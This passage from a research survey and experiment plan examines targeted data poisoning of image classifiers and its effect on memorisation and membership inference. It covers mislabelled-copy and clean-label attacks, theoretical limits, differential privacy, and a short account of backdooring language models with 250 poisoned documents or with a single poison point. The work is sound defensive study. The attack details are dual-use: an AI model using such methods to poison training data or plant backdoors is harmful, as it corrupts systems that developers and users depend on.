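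However, this doesn't show that self-influence rose. Borkar and colleagues did not compare these models with ones that had never trained on the address, and a model might generate an address of the form firstname.lastname from names elsewhere in its training data.

### Clean-label versions

All the single-record attacks above need wrong labels. In *Amplifying Membership Exposure via Data Poisoning*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2022) tried to poison the model without using wrong labels, but they targeted a whole class at a time rather than a single record.

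The method is a form of feature collision. To expose the training pictures of planes, the adversary alters pictures of, for example, cats so that a pre-trained network gives them nearly the same features as planes. If the developers freeze that network and train only new layers on top, those layers in effect receive planes labelled "cat". The features that planes share are then not enough to fit the training data, so the new layers have to memorise individual planes.

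Chen and colleagues trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and added 1,000 poisons. They scored a simple membership test by the probability that it ranks a random training picture from the targeted class above a random picture from outside the training set, so random guessing would score 0.5. The table gives the average scores for ResNet50, one of their five networks.

| Training | No poison | Clean-label poison | Wrong-label poison |
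|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained layers frozen | 0.597 | 0.861 | 0.930 |
| All layers trained | 0.584 | 0.592 | 0.942 |

The clean-label poison worked only when the pre-trained layers were frozen, as with Shafahi and colleagues' single-poison attack.

Even with frozen layers, the high score overstates what the clean-label poison achieved. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it raised the true-positive rate only from 1.06% to 1.73%, which is close to chance. Wrong-label poison raised it to 7.38%. The clean-label poison shifted the ranking of members and non-members on average, but it did not let the guesser identify many members with confidence.

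Another experiment by Chen and colleagues also suggests that the effect is local. When the adversary took the mislabelled planes and cats from a different dataset, the score changed by between −0.017 and +0.066, even though these were real pictures of the targeted class.

No clean-label method has yet made one chosen record more influential in a network whose layers are all trained. Gradient matching seems a better candidate than feature collision because it imitates the training signal of a mislabelled copy, the poison that worked for Tramèr and colleagues, and it succeeds against networks trained from random parameters. But its developers tested it on targets the networks never trained on, so their results can't show whether adding the target's own record to the training data would have restored the correct label.

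## How few poison points suffice, and what limits their effect

The single-target attacks described so far used between one and several hundred poison points. Theoretical work predicts how this number depends on the target and proves that some training procedures cap the effect of any poison.

### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose that the more clean examples a learner needs to get a target right, the smaller the share of poison needed to make it fail. Suppose the best possible learner needs n clean examples to label the target correctly with some fixed probability. They conjecture that an adversary can then reduce any learner's accuracy on the target to chance by changing about N/n of its N training points. With 50,000 training points, that would be around 100 changes for a target that takes 500 clean examples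 to learn, and around ten for one that takes 5,000. The conjecture does not specify a constant factor, so these figures are only orders of magnitude.

The adversary in the conjecture knows the distribution of the clean data and can insert and delete points. It only needs to prevent the correct answer, which is easier than implanting a chosen label.

Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture for several idealised tasks. In one, called instance memorisation, there are m equally common inputs, each with one of C labels. The labels of different inputs are unrelated, so a learner can only know the target's label by training on the target. A clean training set of n examples misses the target with probability (1 − 1/m)ⁿ, and the learner then has to guess. Therefore

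probability of the correct label ≤ 1 − (1 − 1/m)ⁿ × (1 − 1/C)

With 10,000 inputs and ten labels, a learner needs about 22,000 examples to reach 90% accuracy. A training set of 50,000 examples contains the target five times on average. Deleting those copies removes all information about the target's label, and accuracy on the target falls to 10%. In general, with m inputs and N training examples, the adversary deletes about N/m copies. The number of examples the learner needs, n, grows in proportion to m, so the number of deletions is inversely related to n, as the conjecture predicts.

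An adversary who can only add points does almost as well. Five copies of the target with the same wrong label give that label as much support as the correct one, so a learner with no other information can't be right about the target more than half the time. A sixth copy is enough to implant the wrong label in a learner that follows the majority. The added copies don't affect any other input, because the labels of different inputs are unrelated.

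Real pictures do share information, which another of the proofs allows for. It models each class as a round cloud of points, with the target closer to the centre of its own class than to any other. If the target is only slightly closer, a learner needs many clean examples to tell which class it belongs to, and the adversary needs to change only a few points to reverse the answer. This fits Xu and colleagues' finding on CIFAR-10 that targets which clean networks often get wrong during training are easier to poison.

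The number of examples a learner needs to determine the target's label should generally be inversely related to the number of points an adversary needs to change to hide it. Suppose the target has different labels in two possible worlds, and the data from those worlds differ only in a share Δ of cases. A learner needs about 1/Δ examples to tell which world it is in. In a training set of N points, an adversary can make data from one world look exactly like data from the other by changing about ΔN points.

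#### What a defence can achieve

The conjecture puts an upper limit on how much poisoning any defence can tolerate. An ordinary network may tolerate far less, so an adversary may need far fewer than N/n points against it.

One defence reaches the limit, up to a constant factor, if its models learn efficiently enough. It splits the training set into separate parts, trains a model on each, and takes a majority vote. Suppose developers split CIFAR-10 into 250 parts of 200 pictures, and 150 models label the target "cat" while 50 label it "dog". Each added poison point falls into one part and can change only one vote, which narrows the gap by at most two. The gap is 100 votes, so 49 added points can't change the answer, whatever they contain.

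Models that can learn from less data allow the training data to be split into more parts, which gives more protection. Wang and colleagues changed only how the training program randomly altered its pictures. This roughly doubled the number of poison points the vote could provably withstand on CIFAR-10, at similar accuracy, and more than tripled it on a dataset of traffic signs.

### Share or number

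If the conjecture is right, the tolerable number of poison points grows with the training set. However, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor every language model tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the larger models trained on far more clean text. An attack with 100 documents failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

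These results don't contradict the conjecture, because ordinary training is not the best possible defence. The result for backdoors also may not carry over to single targets. A backdoor trigger is likely to be rare or absent in clean text, so more clean text is unlikely to contradict the poison, whereas if the target is an ordinary picture of a ship, every additional clean ship supports the correct label.

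*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that one poison point is enough to backdoor some models. The point is placed in a direction in which the clean data hardly vary. Training then makes the model sensitive to that direction, and the adversary later triggers the backdoor by adding a large step in that direction to any input. The proof for linear classifiers requires the poison point to lie further out as the training set grows, but much less extreme points were enough in tests on real data.

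If the clean data don't vary at all in the poison's direction, the poisoned linear model gives the same answers as the clean one on all clean inputs. That is ideal for a backdoor, but it also means the poison can't change the answer on an unaltered target of the same kind. A single-target attack has to work in directions in which ordinary inputs also vary, which makes side effects harder to avoid.

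### Error rates when the adversary knows the target

*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) studies the problem for learners in general. The training set and the target come from the same distribution. The adversary sees both and changes up to a share b of the training points, and the learner then has to give the target one of two labels. The learner's error is compared with that of the best rule in a fixed class.

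The possible damage depends on b and on d, the VC dimension of the class. This is the largest number of inputs to which the rules in the class can assign every possible combination of labels, so it measures how flexible the class is. The lowest error a learner can guarantee is

- proportional to d × b, if some rule in the class fits the data perfectly;
- roughly √(d × b) above the best rule's error, if no rule does, for example because the labels are noisy.

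Reducing the share of poisoned points by a factor of 100 reduces the guaranteed error by a factor of 100 when labels are clean, but only by a factor of about 10 when they are noisy. Noisy labels therefore make small amounts of poison much more dangerous.

These rates give no useful guarantee for neural networks. By Zhang and colleagues' theorem, even a fairly small two-layer network can fit any labelling of the CIFAR-10 training pictures, so its d is at least 50,000, and a single poison point makes d × b at least 1. One point may still fail on CIFAR-10, because the lower bound concerns the worst possible data distribution. The rates are also averages over random targets, so a few targets may be very easy to poison even when the average is low.

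#### Why the learner needs randomness

With noisy labels, an adversary can make a deterministic learner wrong almost every time. Suppose the training set is 10,000 tosses of a fair coin and the target is one more toss. No learner can predict that toss with better than 50% accuracy. The number of heads will almost always be within 150 of 5,000, so an adversary who can change just over 150 tosses (1.5%) can nearly always make the wrong side the majority. A learner that predicts the majority is then wrong nearly 100% of the time.

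A learner can avoid this by taking the majority of a small random sample. In a sample of 67 tosses, the adversary will have changed about one, and one changed toss reverses the majority only about one time in ten. The learner's error is then around 60%.

Chornomaz and colleagues prove that a learner doesn't need to keep its random draws secret from the adversary. For any randomised learner, they construct another that does at least as well even if the adversary sees its random numbers in advance. The new learner calculates the probability that the original would answer "heads", draws a random number between 0 and 1, and answers "heads" if the number is below that probability. If the poison can move the probability only from 0.50 to 0.60, it can change the answer only when the random number falls between those values. An adversary who sees the number knows whether the attack will work, but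 can't make it work more often.

Ordinary network training does not work this way. An adversary who knows the seed might be able to design poison for that particular run, so an experiment should state whether the adversary knows the seed.

### Why average accuracy may barely change

*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) proves a result that helps explain how poison can affect a target while barely changing average performance. If the loss is a smooth function of the parameters and clean training has reached a well-defined optimum, a small share b of poison moves the parameters by an amount proportional to b. The average loss on clean data rises only in proportion to b², because its slope is zero at the optimum.

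The loss on the target is usually not flat there, so it can change in proportion to b. Reducing the poison tenfold would then cut the effect on the target to about a tenth and the increase in average loss to about a hundredth. This doesn't make the poison selective, because the loss on every other input can also change in proportion to b, with improvements on some inputs cancelling deterioration on others.

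Real training doesn't follow the b² rule exactly. In language models trained on randomly corrupted text, Halder and colleagues found that the damage grew as a non-integer power of b, and that the power changed with model size and training time. They reproduce such powers in a simplified model where rare, extreme examples provide much of the information. In one version, damage grows as b to the power 0.6, so a tenth of the poison would still do a quarter of the damage. The language-model runs used more poison than targeted attacks do, and the poison wasn't aimed at a chosen example.

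### Differential privacy

Differential privacy, the limit on how much any one record can change the distribution of trained models, is usually stated with two parameters, ε and δ. For any two training sets S and S′, one of which has a single extra record, and any set E of possible models,

Pr[model trained on S is in E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[model trained on S′ is in E] + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. This ε is unrelated to the limit on pixel changes in gradient matching. The guarantee is "pure" if δ is zero. Private training of neural networks usually limits the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise, which gives a small positive δ.

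#### The limit on self-influence

Let p₁ be the probability that a model gives the target its true label y when its record is in the training data, and p₀ the probability when it is not. Both training sets contain all the poison. Pure privacy applies to the outcome "the model answers y" and to the outcome "the model answers something else":

p₁ ≤ e^ε × p₀

1 − p₀ ≤ e^ε × (1 − p₁)

Adding the two lines gives 1 + (p₁ − p₀) ≤ e^ε × [1 − (p₁ − p₀)]. Since p₁ − p₀ is the self-influence,

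self-influence ≤ (e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1)

This limit, like the simpler limit η described earlier, holds for poisoned training sets. If δ = 0 and ε is below about 1.1, the memorisation score of the target's label cannot reach 0.5, Feldman's example threshold. A positive δ adds only 2δ to the limit's numerator.

Published limits are often looser. Feldman gives e^ε − 1 + δ, which is 1.72 at ε = 1 and so rules nothing out. *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links* (2024) gives 1 − e^(−ε), or 0.63. The tighter limit of 0.46 agrees with *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (2024), which proves that a guesser is right with probability at most 1/(1 + e^(−ε)). If half the models trained on the target, this equals an advantage of at most (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1).

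For the membership claim, the limit at low false-positive rates is much stricter. *That which we call private* (2019) uses the result that

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

Under differentially private training with ε = 1, no guesser can exceed a true-positive rate of 0.27% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, whether or not the data is poisoned. Tramèr and colleagues used eight mislabelled copies of the target example to reach 59% against ordinary training.

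#### The limit on implanted labels

Privacy gives weaker protection against an implanted label, because the adversary can add many records. Each one can multiply the label's probability by up to e^ε, so for k poison points

p(c | D + P) ≤ e^(kε) × p(c | D)

*Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) proves a general version of this limit and converts it into a minimum number of poison points. The adversary needs at least ln(r)/ε points to multiply the probability by r. The table applies this bound, assuming pure privacy, to a label that clean models give the target 0.1% of the time.

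| ε | Highest possible self-influence | Highest true-positive rate at a 0.1% false-positive rate | Fewest points that could raise the label to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.11% | 63 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.27% | 7 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.74% | 4 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 5.5% | 2 |
| 8 | 0.999 | over 99.9% | 1 |

The last column gives the number of points below which an attack cannot succeed, though a real attack may need many more. Against 500 poison points, the guarantee soon becomes useless. Even keeping them from more than doubling the label's probability would require an ε below 0.0014. Altering an existing picture, as gradient matching does, counts as two changes here because it removes one picture and adds another.

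Private training often protects better than the theory guarantees. Ma and colleagues' attacks on two simple private learners worked with enough poison but fell well short of the theoretical limit. They may not have found the best attack, so the gap does not prove extra safety. *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* (2023) reviews studies that disagree about how well private training protects. One early study found some protection against certain kinds of poisoning but little against inserted backdoors.

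### The cost in accuracy

Differential privacy strong enough to limit memorisation also prevents the useful memorisation of rare examples described in Feldman's long-tail argument. At ε = 0.1, training on a rare example can raise the model's chance of classifying it correctly by at most five percentage points. In Geiping and colleagues' 2020 experiments on CIFAR-10, private training that reduced the success rate of the gradient-matching attack to below 15% also lowered validation accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

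Tramèr and colleagues tested a less demanding method, loss clipping, which limits how much any single example's loss can affect training. It adds no noise, so it gives no privacy guarantee. With the limit set to 1, membership inference on clean models was almost as successful as without clipping, but poisoning helped much less. One mislabelled copy per target still helped the guesser, but further copies made it worse at low false-positive rates, because the original record's loss could no longer grow large enough to counteract the copies.

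With clipping, the mislabelled copies still left the models with very low confidence in the true label, but models trained on the original example were no longer clearly distinguishable from those that weren't. Clipping therefore weakened the poison's effect on membership inference.

A much stricter limit of 0.001 reduced membership inference on clean models almost to chance, but poison could still raise the true-positive rate up to threefold. Test accuracy also fell from 91% to 87%, which is about 45% more errors.

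### Predictions an experiment could check

The Lethal Dose Conjecture predicts that a target needing ten times as many clean examples to learn should need about a tenth as many poison points to attack. An experimenter could train clean networks on subsets of increasing size, record how many examples it takes to predict each target reliably, and compare that with the smallest number of poison points that makes the prediction wrong. A clear inverse relationship would support the conjecture. Failing to find one would be weaker evidence against it, because the network may not be the most efficient learner and the attack may not be the best one. Repeating the attack with half as much clean data would also show whether success depends on the number of poison points or on their share of the training set.

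The privacy limits are theorems, so an experiment can't refute them. If self-influence were clearly above 0.46 at a claimed ε of 1, the private training program would probably have a mistake in it. An experiment can show how close poisoning brings self-influence to the limit, and whether self-influence stays low at ε = 8, where the theory allows almost any value.

The experimenter should test a wide range of poison budgets, because more poison doesn't always have more effect. In the fine-tuning experiments in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), the rate of unwanted German answers first rose and then fell as the poisoned share of a fixed-size training set grew. One model trained only on 5,000 poisoned examples gave no German answers. For each budget, the experimenter should record the change on the target and the rise in average clean loss. If the smooth theory holds, halving a small budget should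 halve the change on the target and quarter the rise in clean loss.

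## Designing the experiment

The mislabelled-copies experiment by Tramèr and colleagues is the closest precedent for a decisive test, but they did not report how often the models predicted each label. The design below uses the same kind of poison on CIFAR-10, counts how often the models predict each label, and tests all four combinations of with or without the record and with or without the poison.

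### What the adversary knows and may add

The experimenter should decide what the adversary knows and can do before making any poison. A good starting point is a strong adversary who knows the target's picture, its true label and the developers' training program, and who may add at most 16 points with any labels. This adversary does not know the random seed, or whether the target's record is in the training set.

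The adversary makes each target's poison once, and the same points go into models trained with the record and models trained without it.

It also matters whether the adversary adds points or alters existing ones. Xu and colleagues replace clean pictures with altered versions of them, as most research on targeted attacks does, and this keeps the classes balanced. They note that replacing is easier for the adversary than adding, because it leaves fewer clean pictures and makes the poison a slightly larger share of the data. But an outsider usually can't delete other people's data, so the main test should only add points.

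A follow-up experiment could use gradient matching to make clean-label poisons for a few targets. Mislabelled copies take no computation to make, whereas Xu and colleagues' gradient-matching runs on CIFAR-10 took up to an hour and 40 minutes. The clean training set for the follow-up has to contain the unaltered originals of the poison pictures, so that the clean and poisoned sets differ only in the pixel changes.

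### Choosing the targets

Near-duplicates must be removed first because they can hide what a record contributes. Carlini and colleagues identified near-duplicates with free software that compares pictures by their representations in a neural network. They set the similarity threshold at 0.85 and checked a random sample of the matches by eye. Removing the 5,275 duplicates they found leaves 44,725 training pictures.

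The experimenter then needs a rough estimate of how models treat each picture without poison. Training 250 pilot networks, each on a random half of the data, is enough. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) uses the same numbers. With them, Feldman and Zhang's limit gives a variance of about 0.016, or a standard deviation of about 0.13, which is precise enough for sorting pictures into groups but not for a final result. On text datasets, *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* reports a correlation of at least 0.992 between rankings from 192 models and rankings from 400, although the 400 included the 192.

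The pilot results divide the pictures into three strata:

- **Typical:** at least 95% of models label the picture correctly, whether or not they trained on it.
- **Borderline:** between 40% and 80% of models that didn't train on the picture get it right.
- **Rare:** nearly all models that trained on the picture get it right, but fewer than 30% of the others do.

These cut-offs are arbitrary, but the experimenter has to set them before seeing any poisoned model. The experimenter then draws 20 targets at random from each stratum, for a total of 60. Stratifying is important because targets differ so much in how easily poison affects them. Self-influence also has the most room to rise for typical targets. It has little room to rise for rare ones, but they are still useful for testing the implanting claim and whether an adversary can lower self-influence.

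Some pictures in the rare stratum, such as the bird labelled "cat", will be mislabelled in CIFAR-10 itself. The experimenter should look at every rare candidate and set these aside, because their "true label" is already wrong.

Each target also needs a wrong label for the adversary to aim at. The experimenter draws it at random, leaving out any label that more than 5% of the pilot models already give the target.

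The strata are only a guide for drawing targets. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, notes that the subsampling method assumes that findings about models trained on subsets also hold for models trained on the full data. But *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* reports that memorisation scores depend on the amount of training data, so a picture that is borderline for models trained on half the data may be typical for models trained on all of it. The baseline rates should therefore come from the main experiment.

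### The crossed design

For each target, a training set either contains the record or doesn't, and either contains the poison or doesn't. This gives four cells:

| | Record left out | Record included |
|---|---|---|
| **No poison** | A | B |
| **Poison** | C | D |

If each letter stands for the share of models in that cell that give the target its true label, then

change in self-influence = (D − C) − (B − A)

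Statisticians call this quantity an interaction because it measures how much the effect of one factor depends on the other. To test the implanting claim, the experimenter compares how often the models in C and A give the adversary's chosen label.

Cell B is needed mainly for the borderline and rare targets. Clean models nearly always get a typical picture right if they trained on it, but assuming the same baseline is least safe for borderline and rare pictures.

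Every model gets its own random seed. Using the same seed in all four cells would probably do little to reduce noise, because tiny differences early in training are enough to make otherwise identical runs diverge.

### Control arms

Four mislabelled copies of a ship change the training set in several ways at once. They add data, repeat one picture, introduce wrong labels and contradict the target's record. Three control arms, each with the same number of added points, help to separate these effects:

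- **Correct copies of the target** repeat the picture without contradicting it. They should lower the self-influence of a rare target.
- **Mislabelled copies of an unrelated picture** contain the same kind of error but leave the target alone. The unrelated picture should come from the target's class, and its copies should have the same wrong label as the poison.
- **Ordinary clean pictures**, which the experimenter sets aside at the start, only add data.

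Each control needs models trained with and without the target's record. If copies of an unrelated ship raise the target's self-influence as much as copies of the target do, the poison works by making the model confuse ships with frogs in general. Carlini and colleagues used a similar control in their deletion experiment. Deleting the 5,000 pictures that were hardest to identify as members did not reproduce the effect of deleting the most exposed ones.

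The experiment also needs positive controls, where the right answer is known in advance. The nearest-neighbour construction by Tramèr and colleagues is easy to run. With their five poison points, the analysis program must report that self-influence rose from 0 to 1, and if it doesn't, the program has a bug. To test the networks themselves, the experimenter can mislabel a few typical pictures without adding copies. Networks that memorise should give such a picture its wrong label if they trained on it and its original label if they didn't. If they don't do this, a negative result for the poison would be weak evidence that the poison doesn't work, because the training procedure may not make networks memorise any single contradictory record.

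### Doses

Tramèr and colleagues used 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 copies. Three copies would be worth testing too, because the range that raises self-influence may be very narrow.

One mislabelled copy might be the best dose for some targets. Suppose the training program doesn't crop or flip pictures. The target's record and the copy are then identical inputs with different labels, "ship" and "frog", and no network can fit both. With one of each, the labels are tied, and the target's resemblance to other ships may lead the network to answer "ship". If the record is missing, no identical picture is labelled "ship", and a network that memorises the copy will answer "frog". Self-influence would then be close to 1. With a second copy, "frog" would outnumber "ship" by two to one even when the record is present, and self-influence could drop back towards 0.

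Real networks don't always fit a lone wrong label, so they may not follow this argument exactly. For some targets, two or three copies may be needed to change the answer of models trained without the record. But the argument is consistent with the very small doses that Chaudhari and colleagues' adaptive attack needed on CIFAR-10. Someone who tested only 8 or 16 copies might find strong implanting and no self-influence, and wrongly conclude that no dose works.

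Gradient matching requires many more altered pictures. Testing it with 50 to 500 would cover the range in which Xu and colleagues saw success rates change.

### One pool of models for all targets

The experimenter can decide independently for each target which models train on its record and which train on its poison, so that every model provides data on all 60 targets. This avoids the waste of training separate models for every target.

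Suppose each target has eight arms: one with no poison, six with different doses of mislabelled copies, and one with four correct copies. Each arm is run with and without the target record in the training data, which makes 16 cells. For each target, the experimenter shuffles the list of models and assigns 196 to each cell, so the experiment needs 3,136 models. A model receives either all of the poisoned copies in a target's given dose or none of them.

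Each training set omits about 30 of the 60 target records, which is less than 0.1% of the pictures. The estimates are therefore much closer to true leave-one-out values than estimates from models trained on 50% or 70% of the data.

#### Interference between targets

The drawback is that one target's record or poison may affect another target. *Detectability without Interference* (Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues, 2026) studies the same problem in privacy auditing, where an auditor plants test examples called canaries and checks whether a membership test can detect them. To save computation, the auditor can plant many canaries in a single training run, including each with probability one half. But each canary can change the scores of others, especially similar ones, which makes membership harder to infer.

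For linear regression, Dagréou and colleagues prove that adding canary x₁ leaves the loss on canary x₂ unchanged if

x₁ᵀ K⁻¹ x₂ = 0, where K = XᵀX

and X is the table of all the other training inputs. In other words, the two canaries must be at right angles once the inputs have been rescaled by how much the rest of the data varies in each direction. For neural networks, the researchers use right angles between the canaries' internal representations as an approximation.

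They also choose canaries by dividing each candidate's self-influence by the largest cross-influence that any canary already chosen has on it. This rule would be wrong for a poisoning experiment because it favours examples with high self-influence and would exclude typical targets. The experimenter can still keep targets apart by redrawing any whose representation is too similar to that of one already drawn. Varying the wrong labels also helps, so that the poison doesn't push many ships towards "frog" at once.

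Because the assignments are independent, other targets' poison is equally common, on average, in all of a target's cells, so it adds noise but doesn't systematically favour one cell. However, a "no poison" model in the pool lacks poison only for this target. The average training set would still contain about 255 mislabelled copies of other targets, or roughly 0.6% of the data. That is far less than in Tramèr and colleagues' experiment, where test accuracy fell from 92% to 88%.

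#### Repeating a few targets alone

To check that the pool hasn't distorted the results, the experimenter should choose six targets at random in advance, two from each stratum, and repeat the test on each separately, with no other poison in the data. Each target needs four arms: no poison, the target's best dose from the pool, mislabelled copies of an unrelated picture, and ordinary clean pictures. Training 196 models with the target record and 196 without it in each arm takes 1,568 models per target.

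The controls with unrelated pictures belong here because four more mislabelled copies would hardly matter in a pool that already contains hundreds. The repeats also use new models, so luck in picking the best dose can't inflate their results.

### Fixing the analysis beforehand

The main outcome should be the label each model gives the unaltered target picture at the end of training. Seemingly minor details can change this label. For example, some programs average a network's predictions over several shifted and mirrored versions of a picture, so the experimenter has to decide in advance whether to do that.

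Choosing the measure of memorisation after seeing the results would make it easy to find an effect, because different measures can give unrelated results and an experimenter could report whichever one changed. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) compared Feldman and Zhang's scores on CIFAR-100 with how accurately a network learns labels assigned to the pictures at random, and found no correlation. The distribution of Feldman and Zhang's scores had two peaks, whereas the random-label scores roughly followed a bell curve. The paper attributes the difference to generalisation, which affects Feldman and Zhang's scores but can't help a network learn random labels.

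The experiment should measure membership scores as a separate outcome to test the membership claim. They can't replace the label counts, because Mangaokar and colleagues raised the scores of texts that their models had never trained on.

#### Averages and intervals

The main result could be the average change in self-influence in each stratum. Its uncertainty comes from random sampling of both models and targets. If the true change varies between targets with a standard deviation of 0.3, an average over 20 targets has a standard error of about 0.07, however many models the experimenter trains. With 196 models per cell, random variation between models adds a standard error of at most 0.016. Adding targets would therefore improve the precision of the average more than adding models.

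The bootstrap is a simple way to include both sources of variation. The analysis program draws targets and models at random with replacement, recalculates the average, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of these averages gives the interval. The program has to draw whole models, with their answers on all targets, because answers from the same model are not independent.

#### Many tests

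Sixty targets at six doses make 360 tests of self-influence. If the poison had no effect, about 18 of them would still be significant at the 5% level. Picking the best dose for each target causes the same problem in a milder form. One solution is to choose the dose using a random half of the models and estimate its effect with the other half.

For claims about individual targets, the experimenter can divide the significance threshold by the number of tests. With one test for each of 60 targets, the threshold falls from 0.05 to about 0.0008.

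### How many models

Each cell gives a proportion, such as the share of models that answer "ship". With m models, its standard error is at most 1/(2√m), which occurs when the true share is 50%. The change in self-influence combines four independent proportions, so its variance is at most four times 1/(4m), and

standard error ≤ 1/√m

To have an 80% chance of detecting a change at the 5% level, the change has to be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the significance level plus 0.84 for the power). For a change of 0.2,

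m = (2.8 / 0.2)² = 196

The four cells together need 784 models. Carlini and colleagues' networks took 16 seconds each to train on one Nvidia A100 processor, so training them all would take about 3.5 hours. The newer program in *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (Jordan, 2024) would cut this to 43 minutes on the same kind of processor, plus a few minutes to compile the code once.

| Change to detect | Models per cell | Models in four cells | Time at 16 seconds each | Time at 3.29 seconds each |
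|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 | 128 | 34 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 0.3 | 88 | 352 | 1.6 hours | 19 minutes |
| 0.2 | 196 | 784 | 3.5 hours | 43 minutes |
| 0.1 | 784 | 3,136 | 13.9 hours | 2.9 hours |

These are worst-case numbers. If the shares were 95%, 98%, 20% and 90% in cells A to D, the combined variance would be about a third of the maximum, and 62 models per cell would be enough to detect a difference of 0.2. Testing the implanting claim also takes fewer models because it involves comparing only two cells. With 196 models in each, the experiment can detect a difference of about 0.14.

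Stricter significance levels require more models. At the level used for testing 60 targets separately, detecting a change of 0.2 takes about 437 models per cell. Showing that a label counts as memorised under Feldman's example threshold of 0.5 is harder than showing that self-influence rose. With 196 models per cell, the 95% interval for self-influence under poison extends up to 0.10 on either side, so the estimate must be about 0.60 for the whole interval to lie above the threshold.

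The pool with eight arms per target needs 3,136 models, which take 13.9 hours at 16 seconds each. Repeating six targets alone adds about 42 hours, and the pilot networks add about one. Even the slower program could finish everything on one processor in under three days.

The faster program needs checking first. It trains for only 9.9 epochs and uses label smoothing, which gives every class a small share of the training target for a ship instead of giving 100% to "ship". Both choices could make the network less likely to fit a lone wrong label. If the deliberately mislabelled pictures in the positive control don't show high self-influence, the experimenter should train for longer or turn the smoothing off.

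### Training settings that could change the answer

#### Batch normalisation

Many image classifiers contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale each internal signal using its average and spread over the current batch of pictures. In *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks*, Doan, Gu and Alouani (2026) gave random wrong labels to between 5% and 30% of the training pictures in four image datasets, then trained five kinds of network on them with and without batch normalisation. Networks with batch normalisation consistently fitted more of the wrong labels. The result held in 18 of 20 cases when the learning rate was ten times as high.

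Normalisation also made membership easier to infer. On CIFAR-10 with some labels corrupted, LiRA was around five percentage points more likely to rank a member above a non-member when the network used batch normalisation. A gap remained when Doan and colleagues compared networks with similar accuracy on clean data, so better overall learning can't fully explain the difference.

Their explanation concerns the margin, which measures how firmly the network gives an example its training label. In a simplified network with one normalised signal, a training step raises an outlier's margin faster than it would without normalisation, by a factor of roughly

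(γ/σ)² × (1 − (1 + t²)/B)²

Here γ is a scale the layer learns, σ is the signal's spread over the batch, t is the outlier's distance from the batch average in units of σ, and B is the batch size. The formula assumes the network already classifies the rest of the batch well and that those pictures have little in common with the outlier. For γ/σ = 2, t = 5 and B = 256, the factor is about 3.2. With a batch of 32 it is only 0.14, because such an extreme outlier accounts for most of the batch's spread and so weakens its own signal. In the paper's experiments, batch normalisation increased memorisation at every batch size tested, but the formula is still a good reason to keep the batch size the same in every arm.

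Other kinds of normalisation had a similar effect. With 5% of CIFAR-10 labels corrupted, a vision transformer (a network that processes a picture as a sequence of patches) fitted 99.9% of the wrong labels with layer normalisation and 21.2% without it. Removing the normalisation layers may have made the transformer hard to train, so the gap probably overstates their effect on memorisation.

Doan and colleagues did not test poison aimed at a chosen target, so their results don't show how normalisation would affect it. Normalisation could strengthen implanting by helping the network memorise the mislabelled copies. It could also raise self-influence at low doses by helping the network fit the target's own record despite those copies. The experimenter should repeat the main arms without normalisation, at similar clean accuracy, before making a general claim about neural networks.

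A network trained with a penalty on γ/σ could serve as a negative control. In the same paper, a small network fitted 100% of the wrong labels without this penalty and almost none with it, while accuracy on the correctly labelled pictures stayed near 100%. A single mislabelled copy should therefore have much less effect on a network trained with the penalty.

#### Augmentation

Doan and colleagues turned off augmentation, the random cropping and flipping of pictures, whereas Tramèr and colleagues left it on. With augmentation, the record and its mislabelled copies usually differ slightly in any given epoch, so their conflicting labels no longer apply to identical pictures. This could widen the range of useful doses or weaken the effect of a single copy. Running the low doses with and without augmentation would show which. Augmentation can also make clean-label poison fail if the adversary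 hasn't allowed for it.

#### Network size and type

*What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* reports that memorisation scores also depend on the architecture. Feldman and Zhang likewise found that the architecture mattered on CIFAR-100, but different architectures still memorised strongly overlapping sets of examples. The same targets may therefore be easy or hard to affect in several networks, even if the best dose differs. Neither result shows whether larger networks are easier to poison. The experimenter could test this by repeating the low doses on wider versions of the same network, keeping everything else fixed.

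#### Fine-tuning

Developers often start from a pretrained network. This can reduce what membership tests reveal, and freezing the early layers makes some clean-label attacks much easier, so results from fine-tuning and from training from scratch should stay separate.

Fine-tuning can also undermine the crossed design, because the earlier training data may have included the target or a near-duplicate. If it did, the models in the "record left out" cells have already trained on that record or a close copy. The experimenter has to search the earlier data for the targets, or pre-train a network on data known not to contain them.

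### Reading the outcomes

The table shows possible results for a single target. The two middle columns give the share of models that predict the true label, first when trained without the target's record and then with it. The fourth column gives the share of poisoned models trained without the record that predict the adversary's label. Clean models almost never predict that label in these examples.

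| Result | No poison: without → with record | Poison: without → with record | Adversary's label | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 95% → 98% | 94% → 98% | 1% | This poison supports neither claim. |
| Implanting only | 95% → 98% | 4% → 7% | 94% | The poison implants the label, and the record makes almost no difference. |
| Both effects | 95% → 98% | 15% → 90% | 80% | The poison implants its label in models without the record, and makes the true label depend on the record. |
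| Partial effect | 95% → 98% | 55% → 80% | 40% | Self-influence rises from 0.03 to 0.25, but the label isn't memorised at a threshold of 0.5. |
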